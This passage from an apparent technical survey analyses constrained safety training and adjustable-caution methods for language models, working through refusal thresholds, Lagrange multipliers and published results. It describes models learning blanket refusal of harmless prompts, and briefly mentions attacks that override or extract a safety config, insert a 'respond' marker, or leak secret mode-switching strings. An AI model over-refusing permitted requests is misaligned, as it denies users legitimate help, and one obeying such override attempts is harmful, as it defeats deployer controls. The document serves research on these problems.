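The refusal rule shows what a rising multiplier does to a defender that is unsure about a prompt. Suppose that a full answer scores *h* points more than a refusal on helpfulness, whether the request is harmful or not. Suppose also that a harmful answer costs Δ points more than a refusal, while a harmless answer costs the same as a refusal. Under *R* − λ*C*, answering a harmful prompt loses *a* = λΔ − *h* relative to refusing it, and refusing a harmless prompt loses *b* = *h*. The threshold *b*/(*a* + *b*) then simplifies to

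*h*/(λΔ).

Doubling the multiplier halves the probability of harm at which the defender should start refusing. When λΔ is smaller than *h*, this threshold exceeds 1, so the defender should answer everything.

Real cost models also tend to rate a refusal safer than a good answer on a sensitive topic. If they score a harmless answer δ points worse than a refusal, *b* falls to *h* − λδ and the threshold becomes (*h* − λδ)/(λ(Δ − δ)). The table uses *h* = 4 and Δ = 10.

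| Multiplier λ | Threshold if harmless answers cost the same as refusals | Threshold if harmless answers cost 1 point more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the last column, a multiplier of 4 makes blanket refusal the best policy, even though the cost model's error is only a tenth of the gap between a harmful answer and a refusal. Constrained training avoids this only if the defender can get below the harm limit before the multiplier rises that high. The multiplier keeps rising if the limit is strict or the defender cannot tell attacks from harmless prompts that resemble them.

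The prompt mix matters too, because the limit applies to the average over all prompts. Suppose four in five training prompts are harmless and their answers have a cost of −6. The defender could then give a harmful answer with a cost of +10 to every remaining prompt, and the average would still be −2.8. With a limit of zero, the multiplier would fall even though the defender failed on every attack. Adding harmless prompts is the usual protection against over-refusal, but it loosens the limit on harm unless the developer averages the cost over harmful prompts only.

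### Very safe answers that offset harmful ones

The same problem can arise among the harmful prompts themselves. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one response has a harm score of −10 and another +5, the average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, although half of the responses are harmful. In one of their experiments, they used Safe RLHF to train a model that already met the average limit, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training.

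The RePO method replaces the cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero and cannot offset a harmful one. In each training batch, responses with a cost of zero or less train the model on helpfulness alone, and the others train it on helpfulness minus λ times the cost. The penalty λ never falls, and it grows by an amount proportional to the average of max(*C*, 0), up to a cap of 15 or 80, depending on the model.

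Peng and colleagues designed this change for safety, but it should also reduce over-refusal. Suppose a good answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −8. With λ at 1, Safe RLHF's *R* − λ*C* gives the answer 5 and the refusal 8, so training favours the refusal. RePO treats both costs as zero, so the answer scores 3 and the refusal 0. However, when the cost model wrongly gives a harmless answer a positive cost, RePO penalises the answer more heavily than Safe RLHF does, because a large λ multiplies the error and never decreases.

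The table shows the results on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. SACPO is a competing method that trains on helpfulness preferences and safety preferences in sequence. The first column is the change in average reward from the starting model, and the other columns are the shares of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 rated safe, each on its own test set.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
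|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on instructions | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method on both models and did not reduce the helpfulness of either. The GPT-4 column is better evidence than the cost model's scores, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. But the test prompts concern hate speech, malicious instructions, physical dangers and similar topics, so the results do not show whether RePO reduces over-refusal.

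### A safety margin and a final test

An average measured on a sample can meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with HC-RLHF, which sets aside part of the prompts for a final test. It has two stages:

1. During training, the model must satisfy mean cost + *K* × standard deviation ≤ τ, where τ is the limit and *K* grows with the confidence the developer asks for and shrinks with the amount of data.
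2. After training, a *t*-test on the reserved prompts computes an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns no model, and the developer can fall back on the original one.

If the assumptions of its test hold, HC-RLHF keeps the chance of releasing a model that breaks the harm limit at or below a level the developer chooses, such as 10%. No released model broke the limit in 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but this is weak evidence for the guarantee because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. In single runs on Llama-3.2-3B with five increasingly strict limits, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and rated them equal on 15.

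The margin partly addresses safety compensation, because a mixture of very safe and harmful responses has a large standard deviation. If half the responses have a harm score of −10 and half +5, a batch of 64 with Chittepu and colleagues' settings and a 10% failure rate gives *K* ≈ 0.7. The left-hand side is then about +2.7, which exceeds a limit of zero. The final test lacks this protection, because the upper bound on the average over 4,000 reserved prompts would be about −2.3 and the model would pass.

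HC-RLHF also drops the sign terms from the cost model and trains it on rankings alone. Rankings do not determine the zero point of the cost scale, so a guarantee that the average cost is below zero gives little information about how many responses are harmful. The guarantee also holds only while users send the same kinds of prompt as in training, and an adaptive attacker deliberately sends different ones.

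### A fixed penalty with a better cost model

Pandit and colleagues reject the changing multiplier. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

*J*_R(θ) − λ max(*J*_C(θ), 0)

with λ fixed. The penalty applies only while the average cost is over the limit, so the weight is zero whenever the model is safe enough. This answers the main objection to fixed weights, which is that they keep pushing after the goal is met. Pandit and colleagues prove that if λ is at least *R*_max/ε, where *R*_max bounds the rewards, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ would have to be 100. They use a moderate λ in practice, so the guarantee does not cover the models they actually trained. And because CS-RLHF cuts off the average at zero, and not each response as RePO does, safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

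Their criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model is more relevant to over-refusal. Five responses to one prompt provide ten rankings but only five safety labels, so the ranking terms can dominate and push a harmless response's cost above zero just because the others are safer. The cost model also reacts to keywords. For example, it rated a reply unsafe when it told a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. Errors like these correspond to the last column of the threshold table, where a growing multiplier leads to blanket refusal.

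Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words. The classifier marked 786 of 1,000 Safe RLHF responses as safe, and human experts confirmed 714 of those. Safe RLHF's own cost model marked only 94 of the 1,000 as safe. That number is suspiciously low, since a cost model from the same project rated 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's responses safe in Peng and colleagues' tests. The prompts were different, but Pandit and colleagues may also have applied the wrong cutoff to the scores. Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did, so the choice of cost model remains disputed.

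In 1,172 comparisons, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half. On XSTest, reviewers judged that CS-RLHF correctly answered 225 of 250 harmless prompts, against 221 for Safe RLHF, and correctly refused 191 of 200 harmful prompts, against 179. It was safer without refusing more harmless prompts, but a difference of four prompts is too small to show that it refused fewer.

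### Constrained preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable, so other researchers solve the constrained problem with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that AdvGame also uses. Liu, Zheng and Sun show that for a given λ the ideal policy is

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π_ref(*y* | *x*) exp((*R* − λ*C*)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the weight on drift from it. Suppose that a harmless answer scores 4 points more than a refusal on helpfulness but also costs 1 point more, with β at 2. At λ = 1, the odds of refusing fall to 0.22 times their original value. At λ = 6, they rise to 2.7 times.

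Their method, constrained DPO, uses trained reward and cost models to relabel existing pairs of responses according to *R* − λ*C*, then runs DPO on the new labels. It raises λ if the resulting model breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise. The table compares constrained DPO with the first-round Safe RLHF model on 2,000 test prompts, with a limit of zero. The last column gives the estimated share of responses with a cost above zero, calculated from the reported spread by assuming that costs follow a normal distribution.

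| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.78 | 10.63 | 71% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 | 75% |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 13% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 22% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 49% |

Liu, Zheng and Sun call the version with λ = 0.4 the best because it has the highest reward among the models that meet the limit. By the estimate in the last column, about half of its responses are harmful, which is a clear case of safety compensation. Training left the Safe RLHF model, by contrast, more cautious than the constraint required. It went far below the limit and lost most of the available reward. The comparison is not exact because that model was trained from a different starting model, Alpaca-7B.

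Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models to train from three to two. They first run ordinary DPO on the helpfulness rankings. How much this raises a response's probability reflects how much better people rated it, so a second DPO stage on the harmlessness rankings uses that change as a reward score in place of a separate reward model. In the full algorithm, λ rises or falls with an estimate of the current model's average cost but stays between zero and a cap. They prove that the gap to the best allowed policy and the excess over the limit both shrink as the number of iterations and the amount of data grow. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, not to the last one.

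In their experiments, Du and colleagues mostly fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4. On prompts from Dai and colleagues' dataset, these models did better than most rivals but worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model. When they trained the λ = 2 model further while adjusting λ, it improved considerably in under an hour. This is evidence for adjusting λ, but the extra training or the separate cost model used in that run could also explain the improvement.

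### A floor on compliance

All of these methods limit harm and maximise a helpfulness score, so none of them limits over-refusal. A defender that refuses everything meets every harm limit, and only the loss of reward discourages it. The mirror formulation minimises harm subject to a floor on helpfulness:

minimise *J*_C(θ) subject to compliance on harmless prompts ≥ κ

With κ at 95%, refusing everything violates the constraint. The multiplier, now called μ, rises whenever compliance is below 95%, which increases *b* in the refusal rule instead of *a*. If a harmful answer scores 9 points lower than a refusal and each false refusal loses μ points, the refusal threshold is μ/(9 + μ). This threshold rises from 0.1 at μ = 1 to 0.5 at μ = 9, so the defender refuses less often as μ increases.

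Harm can instead be minimised subject to a floor on helpfulness. The floor should apply to the compliance rate rather than the average helpfulness score, because excellent answers to some prompts could offset refusals of others in the average. If this formulation used the same helpfulness score *R* as the one that limits harm *C*, the two would cover the same trade-offs, since maximising *R* − λ*C* is equivalent to minimising *C* − *R*/λ. However, it sets no upper limit on harm. With a 95% floor, a defender that could not tell attacks from harmless look-alikes at all would have to answer 95% of both.

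Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, come close to this formulation by constraining both errors. Their objective keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions, which works like a retain loss. Two constraints apply to individual prompts:

- on every unsafe prompt, the probability of a refusal must be at least ε_U
- on every safe prompt, the probability of a refusal must be at most ε_H

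Each training prompt has its own multiplier. If the cap on refusal probability for safe prompts is 0.1 and the model refuses one of them with probability 0.3, only that prompt's multiplier grows, and the model cannot offset the refusal by answering other prompts more readily. The method adds a squared penalty on violations to the usual Lagrangian because neural networks do not satisfy the conditions under which the ordinary Lagrangian method is reliable.

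Strict constraints on every prompt are fragile if some labels are wrong, as they often are in look-alike data. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the algorithm relax individual constraints, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation. A mislabelled prompt can then exceed its limit slightly instead of distorting the whole model. Across three tasks, including safety in instruction following, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. The constraints limit the probability of particular refusal responses, so a model might satisfy them by refusing in other words. The method also ties its multipliers to fixed training prompts, so it does not directly apply when an attacker writes new prompts at every step.

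## Models whose caution can be adjusted after training

Constrained training sets a limit on harm instead of guessing how much weight to give it, but the finished model still strikes the same balance between helpfulness and harm avoidance for every user. Steerable policies let the deployer change that balance after training, because the researchers who build them think no single balance suits everyone.

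Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, give the example of a public prosecutor's office where an investigator asks why the targets in a case might all be male college students of colour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to answer, even when given five worked examples and instructions that permit the discussion. A children's publisher in the Arab world needs a stricter model, because it wants no alcohol in its stories, though most publishers would allow it.

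The refusal rule supports adjusting caution after training, because the share of harmful prompts differs between deployments as well as between training and use. If a phrasing is 50% likely to be harmful in a training set where half the prompts are harmful, it is 1% likely to be harmful on a company's internal tool where 1% of prompts are. On a public chatbot where 20% of prompts are harmful, it is 20% likely to be harmful. With a refusal threshold of 10%, the model should answer on the internal tool and refuse on the chatbot.

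*One Model for All* (2026) says that standard training commits the model to an average preference chosen by the developer. Engineers make this choice before anyone can see the alternatives, according to *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). Training a separate model for each balance of preferences would solve the problem but takes much more compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports 102 GPU hours for eleven such models and 9 for a single steerable one.

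### Mixing separately trained models

Rame and colleagues fine-tune one copy of a model for each reward and average the copies' weights:

θ(*w*) = *w* θ₁ + (1 − *w*) θ₂

The deployer picks the mixing proportion *w*, between 0 and 1. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting model stay close enough to mix, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce one that doesn't work. The method relies on the hypothesis that the mixed model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the two copies' scores. If one copy scores 4 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and the other scores 1 and 6, an equal mixture should score at least 2.5 and 2.

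Rame and colleagues varied *w* from 0 to 1 on two summarisation tasks, with rewards for completeness and factual accuracy. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The mixtures scored 0.367 on one task, against 0.340 for models trained separately at each balance, and 1.176 on the other, against 1.186. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) compared this method with mixing the models' next-token predictions, which gave better curves for every pairing of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Mixing predictions is slower because every model has to run for every token.

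Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train four models with DPO. One learns to prefer helpful answers and one learns the same data with the labels swapped, and another pair does the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights within each pair gives two preference vectors, φ_help and φ_harmless, which the deployer adds to the base model:

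θ = θ_base + η_help φ_help + η_harmless φ_harmless

Setting each η to five values from −1 to 1 on Llama-3.1-8B moved both scores smoothly in the requested direction. Without the swapped-label models, the harmlessness score was 1.3 instead of 3.3.

### Training one model for every balance

When finished models are mixed, the mixture is never trained on its own answers. Lee and colleagues instead train a single model across the whole range of preferences, stating the preference at the start of each prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The same percentages weight the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards for each answer. During training, a simple adversary shifts the mix of percentages towards those on which the model currently performs worst. On two datasets, this method had the best trade-off curve between helpfulness and harmlessness of six methods, all built on Llama 2 7B.

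Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, put the preference into the weights. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the base model and trains a small adapter for each objective. Each layer's weights become

*W*(*w*) = *W*₀ + *s*(*w*₁*B*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*B*₂*A*₂)

where *W*₀ is the frozen matrix, each product *BA* is one adapter, and *s* is a constant. The preference *w* both mixes the adapters that generate the answer and weights the rewards that score it.

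Karouzos and Aletras tested LambdaMix at eleven settings, from full harmlessness to full helpfulness. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 across the settings and the harmlessness score by 1.98, against 0.30 and 0.38 for a model that read its preference from the prompt. When they varied only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights, instead of both, neither score varied by more than 0.18. At 40% helpfulness, LambdaMix scored 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness, each higher than any rival's best score on that measure.

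### Written safety rules

A percentage cannot express a policy such as "allow battle scenes but not severed limbs". Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues put a written description of what is allowed, called a safety config, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. To train a model to follow it, they define eight risk categories and write configs that allow different subsets of them. Each training prompt appears with several configs, and each candidate answer gets an error score:

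- 0.1 for every allowed risk it contains
- 1 if it does not address the request
- 3 for every disallowed risk it contains

Preference training then favours the answer with the lower error. A violent scene has an error of 0.1 if the config allows violence and 3 if it forbids it, while a refusal has an error of 1 in both cases. The model cannot learn a fixed response to the prompt, because the correct response depends on the config.

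The evaluation multiplies each answer's helpfulness, from 0 to 1, by +1 if the answer follows the config and −1 if it does not, then averages the results. A refusal scores 0. The table compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after this training. The version before training has five worked examples in its prompt.

| Configs and model | Score | Helpful and allowed | Helpful but disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
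| Seen in training, original model | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% |
| Seen in training, trained model | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New risk categories, original model | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| New risk categories, trained model | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

The trained model is far more useful than the original, but it also gives disallowed answers more often. The score subtracts as much for a disallowed answer as it adds for an allowed one. If the penalty were more than about seven times the reward, the original model would score higher on the configs seen in training. On the new categories, the threshold is about 4.5 times.

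### Refusal markers with an adjustable threshold

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model to begin every reply with a marker that means either "refuse" or "respond". The deployer forces a refusal whenever the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a threshold *T*. Lowering *T* makes the model refuse more, without retraining.

They tested the method on Llama 3 8B with five categories of requests that a model should decline. One category was safety, and the others included incomplete questions and questions that need information the model lacks. Setting *T* to 0.1 raised refusals in all five categories, but it also raised refusals of harmless look-alikes from 13.3% to 22.8%. Refusals in the safety category could rise only slightly because the model already refused 99.5% of those requests.

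Separate markers for each reason worked better. Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for the two categories with the most missed refusals. Refusals in those categories rose by 5 and 8 points, while refusals of look-alikes rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The marker does not fully determine the reply. In one test, 323 replies began with the "respond" marker, but 46 of them were refusals.

### Choosing among sampled answers

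*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which works without changing the model's weights. In its simplest form, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest *R* − λ*C*, where *R* and *C* are reward and cost scores, as in Safe RLHF. The deployer can change λ at any time.

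Invented scores for three answers to a borderline question show how λ decides among them:

| Answer | *R* | *C* | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1.2 | −10 |
| General and safe | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.8 | 6 |

The middle setting picks the general answer and the high one picks the refusal.

LARA also calculates a default λ from a harm limit τ. The method samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and minimises a function of λ whose slope is

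*g*′(λ) = τ − (average cost at λ)

The average cost never rises as λ grows, so a binary search can find the λ at which it equals the limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. At λ = 0, the chosen answers were very harmful, and at λ = 2.0 they lost helpfulness for little extra safety.

Those results come from learned reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, neither score changed much across the three settings. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models. Alternatively, λ may have changed features that the learned models are sensitive to more than it changed how helpful or harmless the answers were. The models that evaluated the answers and the models that selected them learned from closely related data, so they may share quirks.

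### A trade-off curve or a moving threshold

Changing the refusal threshold affects only prompts whose estimated probability of harm lies between the old and new thresholds. A model that gave every prompt a probability near 0 or 1 would hardly respond to the change. If a model's scores vary widely across settings, it may therefore be changing the content of its answers, or it may be unable to classify many prompts, so that the setting decides whether it refuses them. The usual summary of these curves, the area that their scores dominate, does not distinguish between these explanations.

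Liang and colleagues' results suggest that threshold movement explains much of the range. The table orders versions of Llama-3.1-8B by harmlessness, and its last column shows refusals of harmless factual questions. BFPO trains on a single ranking that combines helpfulness and safety. The model in the last row uses preference vectors built with reinforcement learning instead of DPO.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals of harmless questions |
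|---|---|---|---|
| BFPO | 0.7 | −1.6 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.6 | 5.4 | 21.2% |
| Rewarded soups | 1.8 | 5.6 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors, reinforcement learning | 2.5 | 5.9 | 69.8% |

Models with safer scores mostly have more false refusals. The model in the last row would look best if judged only by its reward scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refuses seven in ten harmless questions. Liang and colleagues note that it is too conservative and use DPO instead.

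Lee and colleagues asked their model which animals one can hunt for fun. At full helpfulness it listed some. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, it also advised checking local laws and licences, which is a real change of content. At full harmlessness it refused, although the question was about a legal pastime. LambdaMix did better on a question about manipulation in marketing, where its most cautious setting declined but offered ethical strategies. However, its fully helpful answer to that question scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than its equally weighted answer.

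The evidence for a real choice is strongest for safety configs, because they change which content is acceptable and the evaluation includes allowed and disallowed requests under each config. LambdaMix also does more than shift a threshold, since it improves both scores at once. But those scores are averages from learned models, and the preference-vector results show how many false refusals such averages can hide. A convincing curve would show, at every setting, the attack success rate and the compliance rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

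### Robustness away from the default

The main published results for these methods do not include jailbreak tests across the full range of settings. The helpfulness–harmlessness curves were measured on fixed prompts, with no attacker that adapts to the setting. This is a large gap because an attacker does not have to use the default setting. If a service offers several settings, it protects against a determined user only as well as the most permissive setting that user can reach.

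Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues ran four general safety tests on their controllable model, using a plain system message and no safety config. The model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time, the same as before training. These tests covered only the default setup, so they don't show whether a config that allows violence also makes the model easier to trick into, say, helping with fraud. This is a reasonable worry because the researchers took only the non-adversarial prompts from WildGuard's training set.

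LARA's default λ has the same weakness as HC-RLHF's guarantee, because it depends on a set of prompts and an attacker's prompts can be different. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues suggest repeating the calibration on resampled prompts and using one of the higher results, but that mainly guards against an unlucky sample of prompts.

Attackers can also target the setting. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues warn that a user's message might override the config or trick the model into revealing it. Jain and colleagues point out that a user who could insert the "respond" marker might suppress a refusal. Neither team reports a direct test of these attacks.

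### Who may change the setting

In 2024, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues described the usual practice as a policy that the provider writes in advance and applies to everyone. They proposed letting other organisations request changes. An authorised person, such as a safety expert at a game studio, submits a config, which the provider reviews and edits. The studio's users then get a version of the model with that config already applied, and never have access to the adjustable model.

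Other proposals rely on secrecy. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025), random strings in the system prompt switch the model between modes. The server inserts them where users cannot see them, and can switch to the refusal mode when a filter flags a prompt as high-risk. The strings must stay secret because anyone who extracted one could turn on the permissive mode. Jain and colleagues similarly argue that API users should not have access to the "respond" marker.

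Some of the methods are harder to restrict. Lee and colleagues put the preference in the same text as the user's question, so a service would have to stop users from adding their own preference. With preference vectors, a negative η_harmless makes the model more harmful than the base model, so publishing the vector also gives people the means to reverse its effect. Liang and colleagues recommend usage guidelines and safety checks before any release, and Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings and restricting them where needed.

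A service could reasonably let any user raise a chatbot's level of caution but let only authorised organisations lower it. A parent who raises it mainly inconveniences their own household, while a stranger who lowers it may endanger other people.

Such a scheme needs a model that ranks the system prompt above the user's message. Some providers already train for this, an approach called an instruction hierarchy, but the training does not guarantee that a model can apply a detailed policy. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues believe that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had this training, yet it scored only 0.281 for following safety configs, and adding five worked examples lowered the score to 0.222.

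## Whether the Lagrange multiplier keeps up with a changing attacker

Most of the evidence for constrained training comes from fixed sets of prompts. In adversarial training the attacker improves along with the defender, so a weight on harm that suits the first hundred steps may be wrong for the next hundred. Dai and colleagues, who built the Lagrange multiplier into Safe RLHF, argue that it adjusts automatically because any change in the model's harmfulness is "rapidly reflected in the multiplier". As their argument predicts, in their third round, when the model was already fairly safe, training mostly held harmlessness steady rather than increasing it.

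Pandit and colleagues object that a multiplier satisfies the limit only on average over training, makes training unstable, and leaves the model open to jailbreaks. In adversarial training, the multiplier could rise too late, climb too far, and stay high long enough for the defender to learn blanket refusal.

No published experiment appears to train a language model with a multiplier against an attacker that learns at the same time. Dai and colleagues added new attacks only between rounds and reset the multiplier at the start of each round. The dispute therefore rests on arithmetic, experiments with simulated robots and one experiment with a small language model.

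Part of the disagreement is about whether the penalty weight on harm or the limit on harm should stay constant when attacks improve. A fixed weight leaves the defender's refusal threshold unchanged. If the limit is fixed instead, the weight rises until the defender meets the limit. When the attacker gets better at disguising harmful requests, the defender can often stay within that limit only by refusing more harmless ones.

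### When the attacks suddenly improve

Suppose a jailbroken response costs +4, a safe response costs −2, and the average cost must not exceed 0. If a share *j* of attacks succeed, the average is 4*j* − 2(1 − *j*) = 6*j* − 2, so the limit binds when a third of the attacks succeed. The ordinary update adds a multiple of the average cost to the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ + 0.1 × average cost)

Suppose also that a full answer scores 3 points more than a refusal on helpfulness, and that a harmful answer scores 6 points more than a refusal on harmfulness. The refusal threshold is then 3/(6λ).

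The multiplier is 1 when the attacker discovers a new disguise, which raises its success rate from 10% to 50% and the average cost from −1.4 to +1.0. The defender takes ten updates to begin recognising the disguise.

| Update | Successful attacks | Average cost | Multiplier after update | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −1.4 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | +1.0 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 50% | +1.0 | 1.50 | 33% |
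| 10 | 50% | +1.0 | 2.00 | 25% |
| 11 | 40% | +0.4 | 2.04 | 25% |
| 12 | 30% | −0.2 | 2.02 | 25% |
| 13 | 10% | −1.4 | 1.88 | 27% |
| 16 | 10% | −1.4 | 1.46 | 34% |
| 20 | 10% | −1.4 | 0.90 | 56% |

The multiplier peaks at update 11, when the attacks are already failing more often. At update 13 the attack success rate has returned to its initial value, but the reward now favours refusing any prompt that is more than 27% likely to be harmful. From update 5 to update 16, the reward favours refusing a prompt with a 35% chance of being harmful, even though such a prompt is harmless about two times in three.

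How long this lasts depends on how far the defender's failure rate drops below the limit. If the rate settled at 30% instead of 10%, the multiplier would fall by only 0.02 per update and take 51 updates to return to 1. The multiplier can also rise faster than it falls. A defender that fails on every attack raises it by 0.4 per update, while one that refuses everything lowers it by 0.2.

The defender's behaviour may recover more slowly than the multiplier, because reinforcement learning can reward only responses the model produces. If the defender has come to refuse some kind of harmless prompt 99% of the time, training has only about one answer per hundred samples to reinforce, even after the threshold has risen again. This effect follows from how the training works, but its size in this setting is unknown.

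Safe RLHF's update changes λ less evenly than the simple rule does, moving slowly when λ is small. At an average cost of +1.0 and the learning rate of 0.04 from Dai and colleagues' later rounds, the multiplier needs about 225 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only about 24 to climb from 1 to 10. After a long quiet period, it could therefore respond slowly to a new attack and then grow uncontrollably.

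Dai and colleagues also estimate the cost with a moving average, which adds delay. If each new batch made up a tenth of that average, the estimate would stay below zero for eight updates after the jump in the example, and the multiplier would keep falling even though half of the attacks were succeeding. In a game like MAGIC, where the defender trains for 15 steps before the attacker's next turn, those eight updates would take up more than half of the defender's turn.

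### Harmless prompts dilute the limit

Now make half of the batch harmless prompts, which the defender answers at a cost of −2 each. The average becomes

½(6*j* − 2) + ½(−2) = 3*j* − 2

and the limit binds only when two thirds of the attacks succeed. At the 50% success rate that drove the multiplier up before, the average is −0.5 and the multiplier falls. If a share *s* of the batch is harmless, the tolerated success rate is 1/(3(1 − *s*)). Once two thirds of the prompts are harmless, the limit tolerates a defender that fails on every attack.

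Wen and colleagues' game uses this equal mix, so adding a multiplier with a single limit would double the tolerated jailbreak rate in this example. The defender would probably refuse less, but partly because of the looser limit.

Replaying old attacks has a similar effect. *DACE* (2026), a co-training method, mixes fresh attacks with earlier threatening ones so that the defender does not forget how to handle them. If half of a batch were fresh attacks that succeeded 50% of the time and half were old ones that now succeeded 10% of the time, the average cost would be −0.2 and a multiplier would fall.

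A single limit can reward false refusals if the cost model rates them as safer than good answers. Suppose it gives a cost of −4 to refusing a harmless prompt and −2 to answering it. A defender that refuses every harmless prompt then brings the batch average to 3*j* − 3, which meets the limit however many attacks succeed. Refusing a plainly harmless prompt loses 3 points of helpfulness but lowers the cost penalty by 2λ, so training favors refusal once λ exceeds 1.5. In the table above, λ passes 1.5 at update 6.

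A developer could tighten the limit to −1, which restores the tolerated rate of one third, but only while exactly half of the batch is harmless. Separate limits are more robust:

- average the cost over attack prompts only, with a multiplier λ
- cap the refusal rate on harmless prompts, with its own multiplier μ

If each false refusal loses μ points, the threshold becomes (3 + μ)/(6λ + μ). With λ at 2 and μ at 0, it is 25%. If refusals then exceed their cap and μ rises to 6, the threshold returns to 50%. Unlike the per-prompt multipliers of Hounie and colleagues, λ and μ carry over to new prompts, because the attacker can change every prompt without changing the two types, but they do need each prompt's type to be labeled correctly.

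### Oscillation and limits that no useful defender can meet

The ordinary update makes the multiplier a running total of past violations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that engineers call this integral control and that it tends to oscillate. The multiplier keeps growing until the violation reaches zero, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the violation does. By then the penalty is too strong and the policy becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls with the same delay.

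The swings are largest when the defender cannot tell attacks from harmless look-alikes. Suppose every prompt in a certain style has a 50% chance of being harmful, and the limit applies to attacks only. With the threshold at 3/(6λ), the best policy answers all of these prompts when λ is below 1 and refuses all of them when λ is above 1. Answering everything scores +4 per attack on the constraint, which pushes λ up, while refusing everything scores −2, which pushes it down. Over a long run, the defender answers everything a third of the time and refuses everything otherwise.

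The average cost then meets the limit exactly, but each saved version of the model is either fully open to that attack or useless for that style of prompt. This matters because the usual guarantees apply to an average over training iterations, and Pandit and colleagues argue that developers cannot average a large model's policies in practice. In real training, the penalty on drift from the original model reduces these swings by making the choice between answering and refusing probabilistic.

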